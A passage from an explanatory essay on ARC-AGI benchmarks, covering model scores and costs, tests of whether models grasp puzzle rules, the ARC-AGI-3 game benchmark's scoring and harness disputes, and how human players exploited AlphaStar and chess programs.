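| About the end of 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's harness | 75% | not given | Poetiq |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | not given | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (maximum effort) | 90.4% | not given | ARC Prize |

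Only the GPT-5.2 score comes from a developer alone. Poetiq had not yet had it checked on the semi-private tasks, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The last row comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which also reports 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders. With high instead of maximum effort, Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a difference of only two or three tasks out of 120. The Algorithmic Bridge newsletter's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported the same month that GPT-5.6 had also passed 90% on both versions, at a negligible cost per task.

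The competition scores are not directly comparable with the others. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, entrants have a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. NVARC scored 24% within that limit, using a model with 4 billion weights.

Sources disagree about how far the cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 tasks has fallen. The ARC-AGI-2 paper estimates that o3 cost $20,000 per task when it scored 88%, while Vahdati and colleagues give $4,500. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, a reduction by a factor of about 1,700 from the first figure or about 390 from the second. Much of the reduction came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

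The foundation's volunteers cost about as much, roughly $7 to $9 per test grid attempted. The foundation paid them $115 to $150 per session plus $5 for each task solved, and they attempted about 26 grids per session.

Vahdati and colleagues concluded from results up to February 2026 that all kinds of system score two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They took this as a sign of a basic weakness in combining rules. Opus 5 does not fit this pattern, with 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, but the small systems still do much worse on ARC-AGI-2.

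### Whether a right answer shows that the model has the rule

Somebody who understands the row puzzle can do more than colour in one more grid. They could explain the rule, spot a mistake, or start from green, yellow and red rows and work out where the grey cells were. In September 2026, Beger and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark, PotARCin, with five tests for each ARC task:

| Test | What the model has to produce |
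|---|---|
| Definition | A Python program that applies the rule to any input |
| Classification | A verdict on each of five new pairs, saying whether it follows the rule |
| Constrained generation | A new pair that follows the rule |
| Editing | A corrected version of a pair that breaks the rule |
| Inversion | An input that would lead to a given output |

A program checks all the answers. For the definition test, it runs the model's code on the original examples, about 250 stored ones and 50 new ones. To pass the classification test, the model has to judge all five pairs correctly.

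Beger and colleagues tested five models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and on 50 new tasks of their own, called P-ARC. They ran every test twice.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1: answer grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five tests | P-ARC: answer grid | P-ARC: all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
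| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Gemini and Claude do equally well on the ordinary test but score 20 points apart on the stricter one. Kimi is last on the ordinary test but well ahead of MiniMax when all five tests count. Checking only the answer grid therefore misses real differences between models.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five on only 44% of tasks. The models did better than that, because a task that is easy in one test tends to be easy in the others.

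Much of the rest is inconsistency between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 tasks were in both groups. On 20 tasks that it had passed completely, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given one test five times. Testing different uses of the rule finds more failures than repeating one test, but repetition alone would have found most of them.

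Beger and colleagues also compared each model's program with its other answers. When the program was correct and another answer was wrong, they matched only 21.1% of the time on ARC-AGI-1. The researchers see this as the model's answers contradicting a rule it had already produced, which is true, but a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. Each test also began with a fresh prompt, so the model had to infer the rule again without seeing its earlier program.

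The models mostly used low reasoning settings, which matters because Claude's score on all five tests fell from 37.6% to 21.8% without its thinking budget. The most important gap is that nobody has given ordinary people the five tests. People who solve a puzzle at a glance might still fail to write a correct general rule for it. PotARCin shows that a correct grid is weak evidence that the solver firmly grasps the rule, but without human results it can't show that people grasp the rule any more firmly than models do.

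### Practice on similar tasks

Secrecy stops a developer from training on the test tasks, but not on thousands of similar ones. RE-ARC and another program, ARC-GEN, can produce endless new examples of existing tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a more powerful method, in which a model invents new puzzles and solves them, software checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can yield millions of tasks, enough that a secret task will probably closely resemble some of them.

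Competitors openly train on synthetic data. NVARC combined large amounts of it with test-time training, and Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%. The makers of the leading commercial models rarely disclose this much about their training.

The foundation believes that the same thing has happened with those models, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, ARC's colours for those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material. But the public tasks exist partly for training, and knowing the colours doesn't help anyone find a rule. In their 2025 report, Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't measure how much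 such exposure raises scores.

P-ARC offers a rough check on whether familiarity raised scores, because its tasks were new to every model. All five models did much worse on P-ARC than on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which is what we would expect if familiarity had helped. But P-ARC is also harder than ARC-AGI-1, and its makers place its difficulty between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64% on P-ARC, close to its 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, even though P-ARC allowed only one attempt. GPT-5.4's fall from 84.2% to 31% is more suspicious, but nobody has separated the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity.

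A model that has practised on a million grid puzzles still has to learn during a secret task, because it must find the right rule from about three demonstrations. Like the small transformer that practised on linear functions, it may have become a fast learner of new problems of the kind it practised on. A high score is good evidence of that narrower ability, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the model would learn something unlike its practice material. The cost per task also doesn't include the practice.

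The 2025 report accepts that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some real ability to handle new problems. It argues that this ability works only where the model's training covers the subject well and the answers can be checked, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in the same way. This overstates the difference, since people were much slower at the platform game without its familiar visual clues.

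The report also predicted that reaching high accuracy on these puzzles was now mostly a matter of engineering, while doing so efficiently would need new scientific ideas. Opus 5's score of 90.4% supports the first prediction. The second is hard to test with the same puzzles because the developers don't say how many similar ones their models have been trained on. For future benchmarks, the foundation recommends secret tasks of a different kind from any public ones, and it built ARC-AGI-3 from unfamiliar games instead of grid puzzles.

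## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

The grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come with worked examples, but in ordinary life people often have to find their own evidence by trying things and seeing what happens. To test this kind of learning, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no stated rules or goal, in March 2026. At release, every leading model scored under 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7%, or 99.9% when it could keep its private reasoning from one move to the next.

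### What a player faces

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the benchmark, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary from game to game and can include five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells a new player this, or which shape the keys control, or where to go, so the player has to find out by trying the controls and watching what changes.

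Each game has at least six levels, and a player finishes a level by meeting an unstated winning condition. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. AI models receive a short prompt saying that they are playing a game, that the goal is to win, and that they should reply with their next action.

Like the grid puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, so the designers ruled out letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. To check for overlap within the set, they asked whether one program could solve two games and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. They also ran random play for up to a million steps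 to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration, keeps 55 for testing commercial models, and reserves the other 55 for its competition. That makes more than four private games for every public one, and the private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, which gave developers plenty of practice material.

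### How the score works

The ARC-AGI-3 score measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game compared with people. A move is anything the player does that affects the game, so thinking and running software between moves don't count.

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and takes the middle one as the human baseline (with an even number of people, the slower of the middle two). If the baseline is *h* moves and the model takes *a* moves,

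level score = (*h* / *a*)²

A model that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The paper squares the ratio of baseline moves to the model's moves because the ratio alone would give 50% to a model that takes twice as many moves as a person, which would overrate inefficient play.

A level can earn at most 115%. Without a cap, a model that found a two-move shortcut through a 20-move level would score 10,000% on it and distort the average. (The formula printed in the paper squares the 1.15, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%.)

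The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is a made-up game with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

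The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 5.5/15, or 37%, although it finished four of the five levels. Another rule limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. That share is 10/15 in this game, so even perfect play on the first four levels would earn 67%. The final result is the average over all games.

To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level. Finishing at that point would earn only 4%, so the foundation considers the effect on scores negligible. But the limit could lower a score more if the model was slow to understand an early level, because it would never reach the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

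### The dispute over the human baseline

The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. About ten first-time players tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans solve 100% of the benchmark means that somebody solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another, bp35.

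At first, the baseline was the second-best player and the cap was 100%. A critic who posts on X as scaling01 objected that this compared AI with an unusually good player, and that squaring then made the gap look larger. In a Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3*, commenters repeated the criticism, and one estimated that a typical person who solved 60% of the levels in 1.5 times the baseline number of moves would score only about 27%. Another complained that a score of 5% could mean almost anything. A model could get it by playing one game in 20 perfectly, or by finishing every level of every game in about 4.5 times the baseline number of moves.

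Chollet replied in the same discussion that the formula was meant to give little credit for brute force and to reward the harder levels, and that it came from a standard measure in robot navigation. The testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, and even the best of them used many more moves than a perfect player would. He considered the second-best result very achievable.

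In April 2026, the foundation nevertheless moved the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. It had found a level where an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best result depended partly on luck. It had also noticed that a player could easily beat the baseline on all levels but one and still score below 100%. The change raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.25% to 0.50%, which didn't change the overall picture of AI at the time.

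The new baseline still leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. This matters most on the last levels, which count the most and which only the more successful players reach. *momom2's Shortform* accuses the foundation of choosing a measure that guarantees a high human score. OpenAI later used the published recordings to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore well above average human performance. Early headlines comparing 100% for humans with under 1% for AI exaggerated the gap, though those models still scored far below the average tester.

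### Results from March to September 2026

These are the foundation's results on the semi-private games with its standard set-up:

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
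| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figures use the revised scoring. The next two come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

A crude method had seemed more promising in 2025, when the foundation held a preview competition with three hidden games. The winner scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen, then tried as many of those as it could in search of a combination that happened to work. The scoring and the games have changed since, so this result can't be compared with those in the table.

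The prompt also changed partway through. The original hinted that a model's reply would still be available on its next turn, but GPT and Gemini models often replied with only the name of an action, so their replies contained no notes for later turns. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the new prompt states explicitly that context carries forward. The foundation did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of the improvement after the spring may therefore come from clearer instructions, though this could hardly explain a rise from 1.5% to 62.7% under the new prompt.

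Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had finished before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation attributes this to better logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan with less help. The foundation also says Opus 5 translated the games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the researchers hadn't seen a model do before.

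### What a model remembers between moves

A model plays these games through a harness, the software that gives it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, since it had already beaten the much longer game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the foundation's harness.

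The harness kept the model's past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but discarded its private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 frames, fewer than the 50 or so moves that one level of the game vc33 requires.

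OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much as before. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but that score is from the harder private games.

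According to The Decoder, Chollet responded that a harness mustn't be custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge about it, but that general settings any customer can use are acceptable. He granted that using different settings for different companies could create a parity problem, but he thought this was tolerable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways. In its Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. These are its scores on the 55 semi-private games, with total costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

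| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. That is odd if the benefit comes mainly from saved reasoning, since there should be little to save when reasoning is off. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle a conversation, probably matters a great deal, but these figures can't separate the effects.

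The foundation compares models by their Standard results because every model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW, which had made the same comparison, says the scores on the same harness are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

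The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking when they pressed the last key. Someone who kept only written notes and forgot every plan as soon as they acted on it would probably play much worse too. The foundation now reports both results.

### Harnesses that people build for the games

Memory settings are general, but a harness can also contain strategies that people devised specifically for these games. The foundation worries that a high score would then reflect the skill of whoever built the harness. As an example, its paper describes a harness from Duke University that lets a model write Python code to search its record of past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% in the game BP35.

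The paper concludes that success on games a harness's builders have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. Its example is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The foundation says it had researchers build harnesses around three other games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. By that account, TR87, where the Duke harness worked, was as new to its builders as BP35, where it failed. BP35 is also among the hardest public games for people. Only two of 14 testers finished it, while six of 12 finished TR87.

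In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter objected that people see a picture while models receive the grid as text. Chollet joked that a truly equal test would make robots come to the testing centre and use the keyboard. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game from text, so the format doesn't always prevent a model from playing well. It may still be a handicap, because small networks solved far more of the earlier grid puzzles when they were designed to represent two dimensions.

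Newer models need less specialised help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 completed every level with the company's ordinary software for building AI agents, and TNW mentions that Opus 5 also cleared every level with an Nvidia harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that harness scores for ARC-AGI-3 are self-reported and come from the public games. ARC Prize also wrote a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves, so public scores prove little unless someone inspects the method. If results like these hold up on private games, the official 30.2% understates how well Opus 5 can learn a game when it can store what it finds out and run code.

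### Practice on similar games and the Witness test

A company can also train the model itself on similar games, as may have happened with the grid puzzles. The Decoder notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was in development after ARC-AGI-3 appeared. Anthropic could have hired people to label useful moves and failed attempts in such puzzles, then rewarded the model for discovering rules and correcting its mistakes. The company hasn't explained the gain, and there is no evidence that it trained on the test games themselves.

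One way to look for this kind of practice is to test a model on different games that no developer could have targeted. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. That was a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5, even though The Decoder puts models of the Fable class at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score rose twentyfold on ARC-AGI-3 but by far less on Witness.

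In one of the Witness games, a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It had seen only the opening screen, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle. In another Witness game, which combined its rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning would expect this pattern from training on data for a particular genre, but he can't tell from the scores what data Anthropic used.

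Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a conventional puzzle may not test novelty at all, and that one poor result could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve across Witness overall, but by much less. He expects interactive puzzles to progress as coding did, where models first mastered the popular benchmarks and then became more widely useful as developers trained them on harder cases.

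One unusual game isn't enough to show that Opus 5 can't handle novelty. The smaller gain across all of Witness is better evidence and suggests that a good part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to games of that kind. But the two tests differ in difficulty and scoring formula, so percentage gains on them aren't directly comparable, and the size of that part is unknown. The Witness results are also for Opus 5, so they can't establish what Astra learned in training.

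### How Astra learns a game

Astra's notes are the best evidence that it learns during play. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls to change the lengths of coloured mechanisms. Astra wrote down the position of each control and planned its changes in lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another game, it recorded the turn, its position, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize says that earlier models also made notes like these, but that Astra's were unusually precise and compact. It describes them as shorthand invented on the spot, but not a full programming language.

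These notes contain facts that Astra could only have learned by playing, such as what a particular control does. They also track the changing state of the game closely enough for Astra to plan several moves ahead. Astra is therefore doing more than recognising a familiar type of puzzle. Its habit of turning a scene into symbols almost certainly comes from training, much as a person's habit of drawing diagrams comes from school.

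In another harness, called PRO-LONG, the foundation let Astra write and run code, and Astra built tools for each game. In the maze game tu93, it began with a program that found routes. It added rules for combat after meeting the guards, then a model of how the patrols move, and it wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Each addition followed a new feature of the game, so Astra was revising a model as evidence came in. The foundation cautions that its human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so these results reflect the model and its tools together.

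Astra also learned from few moves. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The foundation had expected AI models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved. It now sees a pattern closer to all-or-nothing, where a model that has worked out a game's mechanics plays about as efficiently as a person. If that is right, a middling score mostly means that the model never understood some of the games.

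The comparison with humans may slightly favor Astra. Testers had 90 minutes, received $115 or more for the session, and earned another $5 for each game they solved. Extra moves carried no penalty, but extra thinking used up their time, so a sensible tester would often try something to see what happened. Astra could think for as long as it liked before each move. Some people restarted levels to improve their efficiency, but a fairer comparison would pay testers to use as few moves as possible.

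### What a count of moves leaves out

Counting moves makes sense when failed attempts do harm. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion gave the example of brain surgery, where anyone would prefer a surgeon who removes a tumour in one operation to a machine that needs ten. Another objected that a computer has no reason to use as few moves as a person if it gets the same result sooner, which can be true when mistakes do little harm.

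The paper says that action efficiency combines data, time, computing and risk in a single number. The measure counts the data a player gathers in a game and gives some indication of risk, but it doesn't include computing, because a model may reason at any length between moves. The Standard run at maximum effort cost about $475 per game and the best adapter run about $340, while a human tester cost roughly $13 per game attempted, plus the bonus for finishing. The foundation estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

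The number of moves also excludes anything the model learned before the game began, which Chollet's formula would count against it. A model trained on trillions of words, and perhaps on thousands of puzzle games, brings far more to a game than core knowledge. Astra's result therefore covers only the experience needed within a single task, and by that measure Astra did better in these games than the median person who completed each level. The result doesn't show how much data OpenAI needed to produce Astra, or would need to teach it a lasting new skill.

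### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argued at the benchmark's launch that a true AGI would have to solve these games without special help, because ordinary people can. By that argument, success is necessary for AGI, but the foundation had said from the start that success wouldn't prove a system is AGI.

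ARC Prize kept to this position in September, when OpenAI declared that the AGI era had begun. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence for the AGI label was lacking. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and mechanics that always work the same way, unlike most of the situations people learn from. A new employee, for example, may get different reactions to the same behaviour on different days, and gets no clear signal that a stage is complete.

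In March, TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3, a game-based agentic benchmark* (2026) reported that the foundation had started on a fourth version and planned a fifth, and that it would accept that AGI had arrived when it could find no more gaps between human and AI ability to test. In April, OnPageNews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026) reported that the foundation was recruiting someone to lead the fourth version. When the foundation published Astra's scores, it was still deciding what its next generation of tests should measure. The possibilities it named included open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

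## Human players who learned to beat game-playing AI

Human opponents change their play when they notice a weakness, whereas the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same however well someone plays. Repeated contests between a person and a program can therefore show whether either learns from one game to the next. Bouchard argues that AlphaStar has the advantage in a best-of-five match against a professional StarCraft II player but would lose a best-of-100, because the player would work out how to beat it while AlphaStar kept playing the same way.

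### How a fixed strategy loses repeatedly

A frozen system has the same weights in every game, so a player who finds a line of play that it answers badly can use that line again. The system's moves can still vary within and between games. AlphaStar, for example, samples each action from a probability distribution, and its network keeps a memory of the current game, so it can react to what it has seen. But that memory doesn't carry over to the next game.

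Game theorists measure this kind of weakness by exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could win against a fixed strategy. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
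|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is a best response, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25 a game. Freezing a strategy makes its existing flaws permanent but doesn't create new ones, so a player who chose each option a third of the time could stay frozen forever with an exploitability of zero.

Some flaws are much easier to find than others. An opponent would typically need about 50 games of rock-paper-scissors before the evidence favoured the program playing rock half the time over a third of the time by 20 to 1. But if a program sends its whole army to the wrong place whenever a certain aircraft appears, an alert opponent may notice after seeing it twice.

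A player with a high win rate can still be highly exploitable. For example, someone who always plays rock will win every game against opponents who always play scissors, but will lose every game to an opponent who plays paper.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program that trains by self-play practises only the situations that come up in its own games. If it attacks clumsily with flying units early in training and loses, it will choose that attack less often and so get less practice defending against it. A person who has mastered the attack can then put the program in situations it has hardly ever met.

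Vinyals and colleagues describe this problem in StarCraft II. A program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries flying units. Using them well takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps, which the program is very unlikely to find by chance. So the researchers first trained AlphaStar on human games and then penalised it for playing too differently from humans.

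Self-play can also make a program forget, which DeepMind explains with rock-paper-scissors. If the current version prefers rock, the next learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and eventually the program returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the program doesn't improve overall.

One remedy is to keep old versions of an agent and train against all of them. DeepMind found that this wasn't enough for StarCraft II, so it built the league, in which some agents were trained to expose other agents' flaws. These "exploiters" didn't need to be good all-round players. Some trained only against the main agents, and others looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

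The main agents also played more games against the opponents they beat less often. In half of their games, the chance of meeting a given earlier opponent was proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the agent's win rate against that opponent and *p* sets how strongly training favours difficult opponents. If *p* is 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25 and one it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the agent meets the harder opponent 25 times as often.

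The league seems to have made the main agents harder to exploit. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles in which agent A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies that the researchers had kept out of the league, such as building flying units early.

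Even so, the exploiters could expose only the flaws that their training led them to. A person might think of a strategy that appeared in neither the exploiters' play nor the recorded human games, and researchers later found a serious gap of this kind in Go programs.

### Playing against a chess program's weaknesses

People exploited the weaknesses of game-playing programs long before AlphaStar. A traditional chess program searches ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. If a plan takes 15 moves to produce a visible result and the program searches only ten moves ahead, it may not detect the danger in time. Players therefore steered games into closed positions, where the pawns block each other and there are few immediate threats to calculate. This style became known as anti-computer chess.

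Former world chess champion Garry Kasparov used this approach in 2003 against the program X3D Fritz. In the third of four games, he locked the pawns and slowly prepared an attack on one side of the board, while the program moved its pieces back and forth without a useful plan. He won that game, but the match ended 2–2. Knowing a program's weakness doesn't guarantee a win, because the player still has to reach the right kind of position and avoid mistakes.

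This advantage didn't last, as faster computers and better ways of scoring positions made chess programs far stronger than any person. Something similar happened with Arimaa, a board game whose inventor designed it to be hard for computers. A player has about 17,000 possible moves per turn on average, but the pieces move slowly, which helps people plan ahead. In 2015 a program still beat the top human players. In both games, developers overcame the weakness by building better programs, which didn't have to learn from their opponents during a match.

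### MaNa's win in January 2019

AlphaStar's first matches gave its opponents little chance to learn its habits. In December 2018, it beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each, though TLO wasn't playing the faction he specialises in. Korzekwa (2019) reports in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that they faced a different agent in every game. A commenter in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) adds that TLO didn't know this. If he noticed a weakness in one game, the next agent might not have had it. The ten wins are therefore poor evidence of how a single frozen agent would do over repeated games.

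On 24 January 2019, MaNa played another agent live. This one had trained for only seven days and, unlike the earlier agents, had to move a camera to see different parts of the map. MaNa won. He repeatedly harassed AlphaStar's base with a warp prism, a flying transport that can pick up and drop off ground troops.

One commenter in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* wrote that AlphaStar responded to the warp prism, a flying transport, in a perfectly consistent way, "which was exactly the problem". Another, on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, pointed out that AlphaStar chased the warp prism with three oracles, which can't shoot at flying units. A single phoenix would have dealt with it, because phoenixes can shoot at flying units.

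Accounts differ on how much this mattered. The opening report in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* credits careful scouting and a powerful army of immortals, a heavy ground unit. Later in the thread, a commenter reports that MaNa said dropping immortals behind the lines hadn't won him the game.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss:

- The agent couldn't cope with the camera.
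- It hadn't trained for long enough.
- AlphaStar's agents had always had flaws that a skilled player could find within a few games.

Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training mattered most. The agent seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map. It had trained about as much as the agents that beat TLO, which lost 94% of DeepMind's internal games against the agents that beat MaNa. But Korzekwa doesn't dismiss the third explanation, because nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether the stronger agents had ever practised against this kind of harassment.

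MaNa also had some preparation, having played five games against related agents five weeks earlier. After that December match, he told DeepMind that he had realised how much his own play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. He may have had a better idea by the live game of what would work against a program. His win shows that a person can adapt to this kind of opponent after very few games, but it was a single game against an agent that had trained for less time than the ones he lost to.

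### The anonymous ladder games

From July 2019, AlphaStar played on StarCraft II's European ladder, the public ranking system that matches players of similar strength. Blizzard, the game's publisher, explained in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that AlphaStar would not learn from these games and would play anonymously so that opponents used their usual mix of strategies. This is a sensible way to measure ordinary playing strength, but it deliberately prevents the kind of preparation Bouchard has in mind. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how vulnerable AlphaStar is to exploitation when opponents play it repeatedly.

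These are the results for the final version, with wins counted from the game recordings that DeepMind released:

| Faction | Wins in 30 games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 |

For comparison, TLO's rating was about 6,340.

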